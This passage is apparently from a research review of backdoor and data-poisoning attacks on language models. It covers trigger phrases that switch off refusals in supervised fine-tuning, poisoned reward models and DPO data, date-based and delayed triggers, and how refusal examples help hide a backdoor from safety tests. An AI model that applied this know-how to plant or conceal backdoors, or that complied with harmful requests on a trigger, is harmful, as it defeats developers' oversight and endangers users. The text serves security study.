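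An attacker cannot easily predict the loss difference from a description of the group. Rose and colleagues found one plausible clue in the census data, the proportion of people who matched a group's description but had the opposite label. Among selected groups of similar size, a higher proportion was associated with an easier attack. But difficulty still varied widely among groups in which this proportion was also similar.

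Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to test whether larger models are more vulnerable. They flipped labels in groups drawn from census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. With two poisoned examples for every clean one in the group, target damage was 89%, 45% and 22% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on the three datasets.

Most of the difference between models came from medium-sized groups. For example, poisoning the group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhism in the comment dataset lowered accuracy on that group by only 2 percentage points for BERT Tiny, the smallest model, but by 82 points for BERT Medium. A small model may have no way to treat these comments differently from the rest, while a larger one can learn an exception for them. For the largest groups, the poison was a substantial part of the whole dataset and damaged every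 model about equally. Poisoning the smallest groups did little damage, apparently because the models did not generalise from the poisoned examples to other members of the group. This fits poorly with the impossibility theorem, in which the smallest group takes the least poisoning to attack.

Gupta and colleagues found that poisoning harms larger groups more, while Rose and colleagues found that size does not matter. These findings seem to conflict, but the reason may be that the studies measured different things. Gupta and colleagues poisoned each group in proportion to its size, so larger groups received more poison. Rose and colleagues measured the total amount of poison required. If a large group needs no more poison in total than a small one, giving it more will harm it more. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is only a possibility.

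The trend with size may not hold for current language models, because the largest text classifier in *Fragile Giants* was DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. Gupta and colleagues note that Bowen and colleagues (2024), who studied inserted triggers in larger models, found bigger language models generally more vulnerable to backdoors, with the Gemma-2 family as an exception. But Li and colleagues reran published attacks and found no steady trend with size.

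### Spare capacity

The comparison between BERT Tiny and BERT Medium suggests that a model needs spare capacity to learn an exception. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalised this idea for inserted triggers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

A spam filter might score each email by adding up weighted features, one of which is a character that never occurs in ordinary mail. Clean training data don't constrain this character's weight, because the weight doesn't affect the scores of ordinary emails. If an attacker adds training examples of spam that contain the character and are labelled "not spam", the filter can fit them by giving the character a large weight in favour of "not spam". Spam containing the character then gets through, and the filter scores ordinary mail as before.

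Manoj and Blum call the amount of this freedom memorisation capacity. Suppose there are k separate sets of inputs, and an adversary assigns each set one of two labels. The model class can memorise these sets if, for every possible assignment, it contains a model that

- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the correct rule on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. If a linear classifier has d features but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, its capacity is at least d − s, because it can use each unused direction to fit one exception. A linear classifier can have zero capacity if ordinary data fill the whole region in which it operates, because any shift in its dividing line would then change the label of some ordinary inputs.

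They proved that a backdoor of the type they define is possible if and only if the model class can memorise at least one set of inputs that the attacker's trigger can produce. The proof assumes the learner picks a model that fits all its training data perfectly. The number of poisoned examples required depends on the complexity of the model class and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. The poison can therefore be a very small share of a large dataset, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' later results with language models.

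A language model has billions of weights, and users will never send most of its possible inputs, so it probably has plenty of spare capacity, although Manoj and Blum's proofs concern classifiers with two labels. If so, a secret phrase can switch off refusals without weakening them elsewhere. The theory does not guarantee that ordinary training will find such a precise exception. A model that complies whenever it sees a phrase resembling the trigger may fit the training data equally well.

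The argument is weaker for natural properties. The definition requires the model class to be able to give a set either label while remaining correct on ordinary inputs, which is possible only if ordinary inputs have zero probability of falling in the set. A secret phrase can satisfy this at least approximately, but a topic that accounts for 0.5% of requests cannot, since a model that is always wrong on it loses 0.5 percentage points of overall accuracy. Spare capacity may still allow the model to confine its errors to the topic, which would keep collateral damage low. But the clean training data will contain correct examples from the topic, and the poisoned examples have to outweigh them. With a secret phrase, no clean examples directly counteract the poisoned ones, because none contain the phrase.

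The distinction depends on what the safety data cover. If they contain no requests about a rare topic, an attacker who poisons that topic is in much the same position as one who uses a secret phrase, because the only refusals to overcome would be those the model has generalised from other topics.

### Triggers based on time

When a date defines T, membership depends on the state of the world, so the same harmful request can lie outside T one day and inside it the next. In 2024, Price and colleagues studied future events as backdoor triggers. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes another attack, Sleeper Cell, in which a model that uses software tools behaves normally until a set time condition is met.

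A language model has no internal clock, so a backdoor triggered by the date needs a cue in the input. The cue can be explicit, because many applications state the date in the instructions sent with each request. It can also be indirect, such as a search result or a news story about an event after the model's training data ended. Without a cue, the backdoor may stay inactive long after its date has passed.

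To use an indirect cue, the model has to distinguish events it learned about in training from later ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) offers some evidence on how precisely models locate the present. It inferred the year each of 13 models treats as current from the verb tenses the model preferred after the mention of a given year. The inferred year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, and it shifted when later stages of pretraining used data with a different distribution of dates. An attacker who relied on this signal alone might therefore miss the intended date by a year or so, and further pretraining on newer text could postpone activation.

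Time-based triggers weaken ordinary safety tests because T is empty before the trigger date. A developer could test millions of current requests on every topic and still find refusals intact. If the cue is an explicit date, the developer can test for the backdoor by putting a later date in the prompt. Future news is harder to imitate, though invented headlines might work. After the trigger date, every request with a suitable cue falls in T, and there may be few normal refusals left to conceal the attack. The backdoor is therefore likely to attract attention soon after it activates, unless the attacker combines the date with a narrower condition such as a topic.

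Some other backdoors involve time without depending on the date. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a trigger that takes effect only after a controllable delay. The delay lets the attacker use everyday words as triggers, which would otherwise set off the backdoor immediately and reveal it. On four language benchmarks, the attack kept clean accuracy above 94% and succeeded about 99% of the time once active. It needs a persistent record of earlier exposure to the trigger, so testing one input at a time could miss such a backdoor even if the tester used the right word.

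## Harm on triggered requests with refusals kept elsewhere

The theory of spare capacity allows for a model that complies with harmful requests whenever they contain a secret phrase and refuses them otherwise, but it does not predict whether ordinary training will produce one. Several groups have tried to produce one with supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker supplies both the requests and the answers. In most of their experiments the trigger was an inserted phrase, so T was the set of all harmful requests that contained it.

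### GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo as customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The model is old, but the experiment is still useful because it compares several versions of the training data.

The first version of the fine-tuning data contained only 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The researchers tested the resulting model on 330 new harmful requests they had written, 30 in each of 11 categories based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for an answer that did everything the user asked. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5. When the researchers reduced the scores to "harmful" or "not harmful", GPT-4 agreed well with human raters on a sample of 400 answers.

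Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Such a model would fail a safety test, so the researchers built a backdoored version. They added a short trigger phrase to the end of each harmful request and mixed in 100 harmful requests that lacked the phrase and were answered with refusals. In separate runs, they mixed refusals into the harmful examples without using a trigger.

| What the 100 harmful examples came with | Harmfulness rate on plain requests | Harmfulness rate with the phrase added |
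|---|---|---|
| nothing | 91.8% | not applicable |
| 10 refusals | 72.1% | not applicable |
| 50 refusals | 26.4% | not applicable |
| 100 refusals | 23.0% | not applicable |
| 100 refusals, and the phrase on every harmful example | 4.2% | 63.3% |

The backdoored model gave fully harmful answers to 14 of the 330 plain requests, compared with 6 for the original model. A tester without the original model for comparison would probably see nothing wrong. When the phrase was added to the same requests, the backdoored model gave fully harmful answers to another 195 of them. None of the test requests had appeared in training, so the model had learned general habits of complying when the phrase was present and refusing when it was absent.

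The hidden attack was less effective, at 63.3% compared with 91.8% for training on harmful examples alone. The average score also fell, from 4.82 to 3.84. Triggered answers that did not score 5 averaged about 1.8, which is close to a refusal. This suggests that when the attack failed, the model had usually ignored the trigger phrase rather than given a partly harmful answer.

The refusals in the training data probably caused this loss, and the trigger recovered part of it. Without a trigger, the mixed data taught the model to answer some harmful requests and refuse others, with no clear rule for telling them apart, and it answered 23% of them overall. When a trigger phrase marked which requests to answer, the model complied more than 23% of the time with the phrase present and much less often without it. For an attacker who has to include refusals, the trigger increases harm on targeted requests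 and preserves more refusals elsewhere. But the evidence is thin because it comes from a single backdoored model, and the researchers did not test phrases similar to the trigger.

The backdoored model refused plain harmful requests more reliably than models that an innocent customer might have made, so a provider who looked for attackers by counting harmful answers to untriggered requests would have suspected the innocent customer first. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two harmless instruction datasets, after removing examples related to safety. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. These runs used far more data than the backdoored one. They also used different system prompts, which is why their starting rates differ from 1.8%.

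### Llama 2 and a second set of tests

Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, repeated the test on two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, and on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their training data combined triggered harmful requests that the model should answer, untriggered harmful requests that it should refuse, and ordinary conversations. They tried two short triggers and two longer than the requests themselves. The long ones were meant to make the backdoor survive later safety training.

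The test requests came from two sources. The first set was 300 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The harmful training requests also came from AdvBench, but no request was used for both training and testing. The second set was 50 requests from the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC), a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models. The table gives the range across the four triggers.

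| Model and test set | Attack success rate | Untriggered requests refused before the attack | Untriggered requests refused after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 72–96% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Llama 2 13B, AdvBench | 97–99% | 99.7% | 91–99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, AdvBench | 83–96% | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, TDC | 64–88% | 98% | 82–88% |
| Llama 2 13B, TDC | 90–94% | 98% | 68–92% |
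| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TDC | 72–88% | 84% | 100% |

On AdvBench, models could comply with nearly all triggered harmful requests and still refuse those without the trigger. Hiding the harmful behaviour behind a trigger also reduced attack success much less than in the earlier experiment. When Cao and colleagues trained the same models to comply without any trigger, success on AdvBench was between 94% and 100%. With the best of the four triggers, it was between 96% and 99%. This comparison is rough because the datasets differed in size and composition, but it suggests that hiding the behaviour does not have to cause a loss like the 28 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the earlier experiment.

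The TDC results are less favourable to the attacker. Refusals by the two Llama models fell with every trigger. The set has only 50 requests, so some of the smaller drops could be chance, but in the largest, from 98% to 68%, the model refused 15 fewer requests. The refusal examples came from AdvBench, so the poisoned models may have kept their refusals best on requests that resembled those examples. If so, a developer who tests with other kinds of requests has a better chance of noticing the attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no such drop in refusals.

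It is also unclear how much of the drop the backdoor caused, because the backdoored models were compared with the models before any fine-tuning, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. Models with one of the long triggers also scored between 0.45 and 0.6 points lower than the originals on MT-Bench, which rates answers to everyday instructions out of 10. That comparison also lacked a model fine-tuned without the backdoor.

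A backdoored model can look safer than the model it came from. The poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo refused every untriggered harmful request, while the original refused 85% on AdvBench and 84% on TDC. The AdvBench figure may be too low, because the paper separately reports that the original complied with only 4.7% of requests there, which leaves about 10% of answers unaccounted for. The refusal and compliance figures for TDC are consistent.

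The Llama results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the poisoned answers for those models contained agreement to help but no harmful content. The experiment therefore did not test how openly harmful answers affect a model's other refusals. The answers used for GPT-3.5 Turbo did contain harmful content, and that model's refusals stayed intact.

### A hundred times more clean data

In 2025, Souly and colleagues studied the same question with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and much larger datasets. Their fine-tuning data had the same three ingredients as in the Llama 2 experiments, but the answers to triggered requests were openly harmful. Of the harmful requests, they kept only those the model refused before fine-tuning, and they used another model to remove training requests too similar to the test requests. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied.

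The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the absolute number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset. An attacker facing 100 times more clean data would therefore not need 100 times more poison. The researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, changed the number of poisoned examples separately, and took the median of five training runs for each combination.

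A formula that they fitted to the results shows how weak the effect of dataset size was:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, and a number raised to a power near zero is close to 1 whatever the number is. Large datasets therefore lose their protective effect after a modest number of poisoned examples. Solving for β shows that growth from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds

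ln(ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1,000) ÷ (−ln 0.86) ≈ 3.4

poisoned examples to the number an attacker needs, for any success rate the formula can reach. The formula is a summary of one set of runs and should not be used for prediction. It can never exceed 86%, for example, although one of the models reached 96%. The researchers themselves warn that other formulas could fit the same data and that small changes to the data could change the result.

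Other features of training mattered more than dataset size. In the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, slower learning raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's training, the attack needed more of them if the model had first trained on more clean data. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Their claim that the amount of clean data hardly matters therefore holds for poison mixed evenly through the dataset, which is the more plausible case for a contractor who cannot control the order.

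The attack that removed refusals also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Dataset size again made little difference, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. The reason is unknown because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. For this model, the researchers reported only the attack success rate on harmful requests, so it is unclear how well it kept its refusals.

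The Llama experiments did measure refusals, and both clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high across dataset sizes. One randomly chosen model was trained on data that were 10% poisoned, 10% refusals and 80% harmless. It complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, refused 100% of untriggered ones, and behaved correctly on 93% of requests with a similar but wrong trigger. This model separated triggered from untriggered requests much more cleanly than the earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo model, which had rates of 63.3% and 4.2%. Both experiments used the same trigger phrase, but their models, harmful examples and judges differed.

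On the usual metrics, this backdoor's visible weakness is that 7% of near misses set it off. A larger change appeared outside those metrics, on XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill a computer program. The original Llama refused 6% of these questions, and the poisoned model refused 39%. Users would probably notice the extra refusals before they noticed any change in how the model responds to harmful requests.

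The poison may not have caused all of this increase. A comparison model fine-tuned on the same amount of unpoisoned data refused 29% of the XSTest questions, and with 100 questions the difference from the poisoned model's 39% could be chance. Both models also did worse than the original on multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, though the poisoned model did better than the comparison model. On easy science questions, for instance, the original scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and the comparison model 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the decline to fine-tuning data that contained only free-form answers, which made the models worse at replying with a single letter. They suspect that better harmless data would have prevented it. An attacker who contributes a small part of a professional dataset would benefit from such data without having to write it.

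The number of refusal examples always equalled the number of poisoned ones. The researchers added refusals whenever they added poisoned examples, and they enlarged the clean data only with harmless requests. The results therefore cannot show how many refusal examples a backdoor needs to stay hidden, or whether the model would still have refused untriggered harmful requests if the training data had contained no refusals.

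### Reports that refusals collapse

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, reported that training on openly harmful answers destroys a model's refusals even when the trigger is absent. They reran five earlier backdoor attacks on small open chat models, fine-tuning each model on 500 examples, a tenth of them poisoned.

After the attacks on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4, GPT-4o judged 62% to 74% of the models' answers to untriggered harmful requests to be harmful, compared with 3% to 4% after fine-tuning on clean data alone. Adding the trigger made almost no difference, with rates of 64% to 77%, and in several cases the model was slightly more harmful without it. The attacks failed to preserve refusals on untriggered requests because they removed the models' refusals in general.

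Tan, Huang and Li (2025) also warn in *The 'Sure' Trap* that training on harmful question-and-answer pairs can make a model answer harmful requests without a trigger. They cite earlier work that appears to include the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Those experiments support the warning for harmful examples used alone, but the backdoored model in the same study kept nearly all its refusals. Tan and colleagues could not test the claim with their own data, which contained no harmful answers and included as many untriggered refusals as poisoned examples. Even with those refusals in the data, some untriggered requests still received harmful answers, and the attack success rate was on average only about five times as high with the trigger as without it.

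The obvious difference between the collapsed models and the successful backdoors is whether the training data contained untriggered refusals. Kong and colleagues describe the unpoisoned 90% of their data as clean instruction pairs from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, and mention no added refusals. Qi and colleagues had searched Alpaca itself for sensitive phrases and found 1,902 safety-related examples among its 52,000. At that rate, a random 450 examples would include about 16, and not all of those would be refusals of harmful requests. The collapsed models had therefore probably seen very few refusals, if any.

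Souly and colleagues closely examined Llama 3.1 8B, and Kong and colleagues used its near relative, Llama 3 8B. In both cases, one-tenth of the training data was poisoned with openly harmful answers. The Llama 3.1 model's training data also included 100 refusals, and that model complied with none of the untriggered harmful requests. The Llama 3 model complied with 66% to 73% of them. The training methods, harmless data and test requests differed too, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it would be surprising if those differences alone explained the gap.

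### What keeps the refusals in place

All these models could refuse harmful requests before the attack, so their original safety training may have helped preserve refusals in the successfully backdoored models. It was not enough by itself, since fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples nearly eliminated its effect in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment.

Harmless examples made up most of the data in several of the successful attacks, so they might also explain why the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Cao and colleagues in effect tested this by training models on harmful examples mixed with several times as many ordinary conversations, with no trigger and no refusals. The models complied with nearly 100% of harmful AdvBench requests, at least as many as after training on harmful examples alone, so ordinary conversations apparently do nothing to preserve refusals.

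Kong and colleagues' results show that a trigger alone does not preserve refusals. If every harmful request in the training data contains the trigger and gets a harmful answer, the model can fit the data by answering harmful requests whether or not they contain the trigger. Adding refusals of harmful requests without the trigger rules out that solution.

This leaves the refusal examples as the most likely explanation, and the runs without a trigger on GPT-3.5 Turbo support this. Untriggered harm fell steadily as the number of refusals rose from 0 to 100, although the last 50 made little difference. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues changed only the refusals while keeping the trigger, the poisoned examples and the model fixed. Until someone runs that experiment, "harmful examples erode refusals" is best read as describing training data without refusals, and "backdoors preserve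 refusals" as describing training data that includes them.

Including refusal examples in the training data does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests without the trigger. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* found that weighting harmful content more heavily in training could weaken these refusals, even though the data included refusal examples. The falls on the TDC requests also suggest that it matters which harmful requests the refusal examples cover.

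A large surplus of refusals might weaken the backdoor. The experiments above used roughly equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, or at least not vastly more refusals. A developer's safety dataset could contain thousands of refusals for every poisoned example. None of those refusals would contain the secret phrase, which is a reason to expect the backdoor to survive. But the drop from 91.8% to 63.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo may be a sign that refusals also weaken the response to the trigger. The large datasets of Souly and colleagues do not settle this, because the added examples were harmless requests, which a model can answer helpfully whether or not it has a backdoor.

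A contractor who poisons a developer's safety dataset needs to add only harmful examples, because the developer supplies the refusals. A customer who uploads a dataset for fine-tuning must include refusals as well, unless the provider adds its own. Qi and colleagues considered mandatory safety examples as a defence, and these reduced the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0% when the customer uploaded harmful data without a trigger. If the customer uses a trigger, however, the same examples could help hide the backdoor by training the model to refuse when the trigger is absent.

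## The same goals when the model is trained on human preferences

A supervised backdoor needs examples of the harmful answers the attacker wants. An annotator who compares answers cannot supply these examples, because the model writes the answers. The annotator's false labels have to affect the reward model when it is trained, and then the language model when it is trained with that reward model.

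Rando and Tramèr tracked a backdoor through both rounds of training in 2023. Their models are old and small, but several later studies reuse their data or attack.

### How the reward is reversed

The attacker writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret word, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the model to comply with any harmful request that includes the word and to stay safe without it.

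Let r(p, x) be the reward model's score for an answer x to a request p. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

−ln σ(r(p, preferred answer) − r(p, rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. In honest comparisons the preferred answer is the harmless one, and in the attacker's it is the harmful one. The reward model can fit both if

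r(p, harmful) < r(p, harmless)

r(p + trigger, harmful) > r(p + trigger, harmless).

In the reinforcement learning that follows, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the penalty for drifting away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The attacker no longer controls any labels. He can still influence training through his requests, but only if the developer reuses them at this stage, as Rando and Tramèr assume. Even then, a harmful answer can earn its reversed reward only if the model happens to write one.

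### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which each annotator wrote a request and chose the less harmful of two answers. They applied supervised fine-tuning to pretrained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then built reward models from them. They measured a reward model's accuracy as the share of test comparisons in which it scored the harmless answer above the harmful one, so guessing would give 50%.

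Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, cut accuracy on triggered requests from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two model sizes. Accuracy on untriggered requests held up even when 10% of the data was poisoned. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with the poisoned comparisons either spread at random or confined to conversations about murder.

| Share of data poisoned | Triggered accuracy, random poison | Triggered accuracy, murder only | Untriggered accuracy, random poison | Untriggered accuracy, murder only |
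|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.3% | – | 73.1% | – |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 54.4% | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 73.6% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 30.2% | 74.1% | 73.7% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| 10% | 27.2% | – | 74.1% | – |

A reward model that reversed all its judgments would score 100 − 73.3 = 26.7% on triggered requests, so the reversal is almost complete with 10% random poison but only partial with 0.5%. As the poison increased, the answers that had won by the widest margins without the trigger began to lose by the widest margins with it. These margins matter because reinforcement learning responds to the size of a reward as well as to which answer scores higher.

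The attack gave similar results with six other secret strings. Poisoning only the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness worked about as well as poisoning randomly chosen ones.

### From the reward model to the answers

Reversing the reward model was not always enough to backdoor the language model. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with the smaller reward models, collected the final models' answers to 224 test requests with and without the trigger, and scored them with a reward model trained on clean data. The backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons, about 2,100, were poisoned. That is ten times as many as it took to reverse the reward model, and far more than the supervised attacks needed. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes.

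Running PPO for two passes through the data instead of one made the attack work with 3% of the data poisoned, though less well than with 5%. Two passes at 3% exposed the model to more poisoned requests in total than one pass at 5%, so Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoned share matters more than the number of exposures. However, they never changed the size of the dataset, so a larger share always meant more distinct poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later varied the share and the number of poisoned examples separately in supervised training, and found that the number mattered rather than the share.

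Rando and Tramèr suggest that the procedure resists poisoning because it already has to tolerate wrong labels, since honest annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful. Another likely reason is that the model has to produce harmful answers by itself during training, and more poisoned requests give it more chances to do so.

Later results have weakened the 2023 study's other explanation, that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. In that study, a backdoor trained using only supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data did not extend to unseen requests. Later supervised backdoors did, so reinforcement learning cannot be necessary. One difference is that the later experiments started from models that already refused reliably. The supervised models in the 2023 study were much less harmless than they became after PPO, so the trigger had fewer refusals to switch off.

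### What happened to the refusals

The average score of untriggered answers changed little as the poisoning rate increased, which Rando and Tramèr count as preserved harmlessness. But the score does not measure refusals. The paper prints answers from both model sizes to eight randomly chosen harmful requests. At 10% poisoning, 15 of the 16 untriggered answers were just three dots. These answers are harmless, but a developer would notice them immediately.

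The cause could also be the training procedure rather than the poison. The unpoisoned models often replied to harmful requests by asking the user to repeat the question, and Rando and Tramèr describe the whole procedure as brittle. At 5% poisoning, the untriggered answers were closer to those of the unpoisoned models, so this weaker backdoor provides better evidence that behaviour was preserved.

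The triggered answers at 10% also look less impressive than their scores. Six of the larger model's eight printed answers were only a word or two of agreement. A clean reward model gives these a low score because they endorse something harmful, but they contain little that a grader like StrongREJECT would count as harmful.

### One topic or every topic

Restricting the poison to murder made no clear difference to its effect on the reward model. The murder-only poison was less effective than the unrestricted poison at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, more effective at 1% and 3%, and almost equally effective at 5%. The test requests covered all topics, so the reward model had learned from conversations about murder to reverse its scores on any topic when the trigger was present.

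In the full procedure, however, the attack restricted to one topic succeeded with 3% of the comparisons poisoned, while random poisoning needed 5%. The model poisoned on one topic gave harmful answers to requests about murder that contained the trigger, but this behaviour spread only a little to other harmful topics.

The reversed reward was therefore available on every topic, but the language model mostly learned to exploit it on murder, probably because every triggered request in the reinforcement learning stage concerned murder. The model never had the chance to give a harmful answer to a triggered request about fraud, for example, and receive a high score for it. Concentrating the poison on one topic also gave the model many similar requests on which to discover the same behaviour, which may explain why less poison was enough.

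An attacker who targets only triggered requests on one topic needs less poison, and the harmful behaviour spreads little to other topics. An attacker who wants harm on any request needs more poisoned comparisons, spread over more topics. The difference between 3% and 5% is a rough estimate, because Rando and Tramèr tested one topic at a few poisoning rates.

### Learning from comparisons directly

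Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO maximises

ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻)]),

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability before this stage. A poisoned comparison now acts on the probability of a harmful text directly, so the model does not have to produce that text first.

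This should make the attacker's work easier, and *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.5% poison is enough if the examples are carefully selected. The experiments used the same Anthropic data with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. On Llama 2, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% selected poison, 3.43 with 4% random poison, and 2.26 with 0.5% random poison. Selection required a model already trained on the clean data, which an outside annotator would not have, and examples that were influential for one model were often not influential for another. An attacker without such a model would need about as much poison as in the PPO experiments.

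Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to make Mistral harmful without a trigger, which was harder. Randomly chosen poison with a trigger worked better than selected poison without one. In the supervised experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the untriggered attack was stronger, but there the customer chose all the data. Here, thousands of honest comparisons counteract an untriggered attack but not a triggered one, so a triggered attack may be easier for an annotator who controls a small part of a dataset.

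DPO can also teach a model to rank the attacker's answers above the alternatives without making it write such answers reliably. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the comparisons so that two models would express a negative view whenever the subject was artificial intelligence. Pythia-2.8B learned to give the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of the poisoned comparisons, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%. But when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts on the subject, the negative view appeared in only 30% of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen's.

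As Wu and colleagues point out, the DPO formula allows for this because it rewards a difference between the log-probabilities of two answers. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a hundredth of its earlier value. The difference has grown by ln 50, or about 3.9, but the model is now less likely to write the answer the attacker wanted. A simpler explanation may also be that the models partly memorised the comparisons, since the high figures come from comparisons used in training and the low ones from new prompts.

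### PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured how much the outcome depends on the model. They poisoned preference data for 22 open models, mostly with DPO, and compared each one with a version trained on clean data:

attack success = clean model's score − poisoned model's score with the trigger

stealthiness = 1 − |poisoned model's score without the trigger − clean model's score|

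One of their attacks poisoned 3% of the data to make models mention a chosen brand or political subject. The average success rate across four such targets ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family. Without the trigger, most models mentioned the targets at rates within two percentage points of their clean versions. Llama-2-13B was an exception, with a gap of 16 points for one brand.

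The frequency of these mentions rose roughly exponentially with the share of poisoned data. Fu and colleagues take this as a warning that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. But an exponential curve is nearly flat at first, so the result could equally well suggest that a little poison has little effect. For one brand and Llama-3-8B, the fitted line rises only from about 0.06% to 0.25% as the poisoned share goes from zero to 1%.

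The benchmark's main tests of damaged behaviour cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. A side experiment tests harmlessness, using Llama-2-7B and five preference algorithms. The trigger lowered the harmlessness score by 16 to 23 points out of 100, while untriggered scores stayed within two points of the clean model's. An attacker wants this pattern, but the average drop could reflect either slightly worse answers everywhere or full compliance with some requests. The attack was less well hidden when the same algorithms learned to be unhelpful on triggered requests, as untriggered helpfulness changed by 9 to 21 points. The IPO algorithm resisted both attacks best but also showed the largest change in untriggered behaviour.

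Fu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor generalised to years absent from training. They stated the current year in each prompt, using 2022 or 2023 in the clean data and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned data. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For the unseen years, it was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had apparently learned a cutoff date rather than just the two poisoned years, which is what an attacker with a date-based trigger would need.

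### Poison in more than one stage

Most of these studies examine preference training alone, but an attacker may also have access to the supervised fine-tuning data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of poisoning at the two stages on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

Poisoning 90 examples, or 2% of the refusal examples in the supervised data, gave an attack success rate above 90% after supervised fine-tuning. Clean preference training with either PPO or DPO then brought the rate close to zero. A backdoor planted in the supervised data can therefore look very effective in a study that stops after supervised fine-tuning but barely work in the finished model.

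On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning the DPO data alone reached 100% success only when 2% of the comparisons were poisoned. Poisoning the reward data alone had no meaningful effect, even at 5%. Poisoning the supervised data as well, with the same trigger, worked for both DPO and PPO. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the supervised refusals and at most 1% of the comparisons gave nearly complete success. With PPO, two attacks that had each failed alone succeeded when combined.

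Rando and Tramèr's main experiments in 2023 poisoned the supervised data as well as the reward data, for simplicity, so their main results don't directly contradict the failure of poisoned reward data alone. However, they state that the attack also works when the supervised data is clean. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on 4,500 refusal examples before PPO, so those models probably wrote harmful answers too rarely for the reversed reward to reinforce them. Poisoned supervised data would supply those answers, and the poisoned reward model would keep the model producing them. If this explanation is right, a contractor who can only compare answers poses little threat to a model that already refuses well, unless someone has also poisoned an earlier stage.

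### Rewards without annotators

Developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the program assigns the reward, so no annotator compares responses. Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO, the algorithm commonly used for this method, because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences. However, an attacker can still supply some of the training problems.

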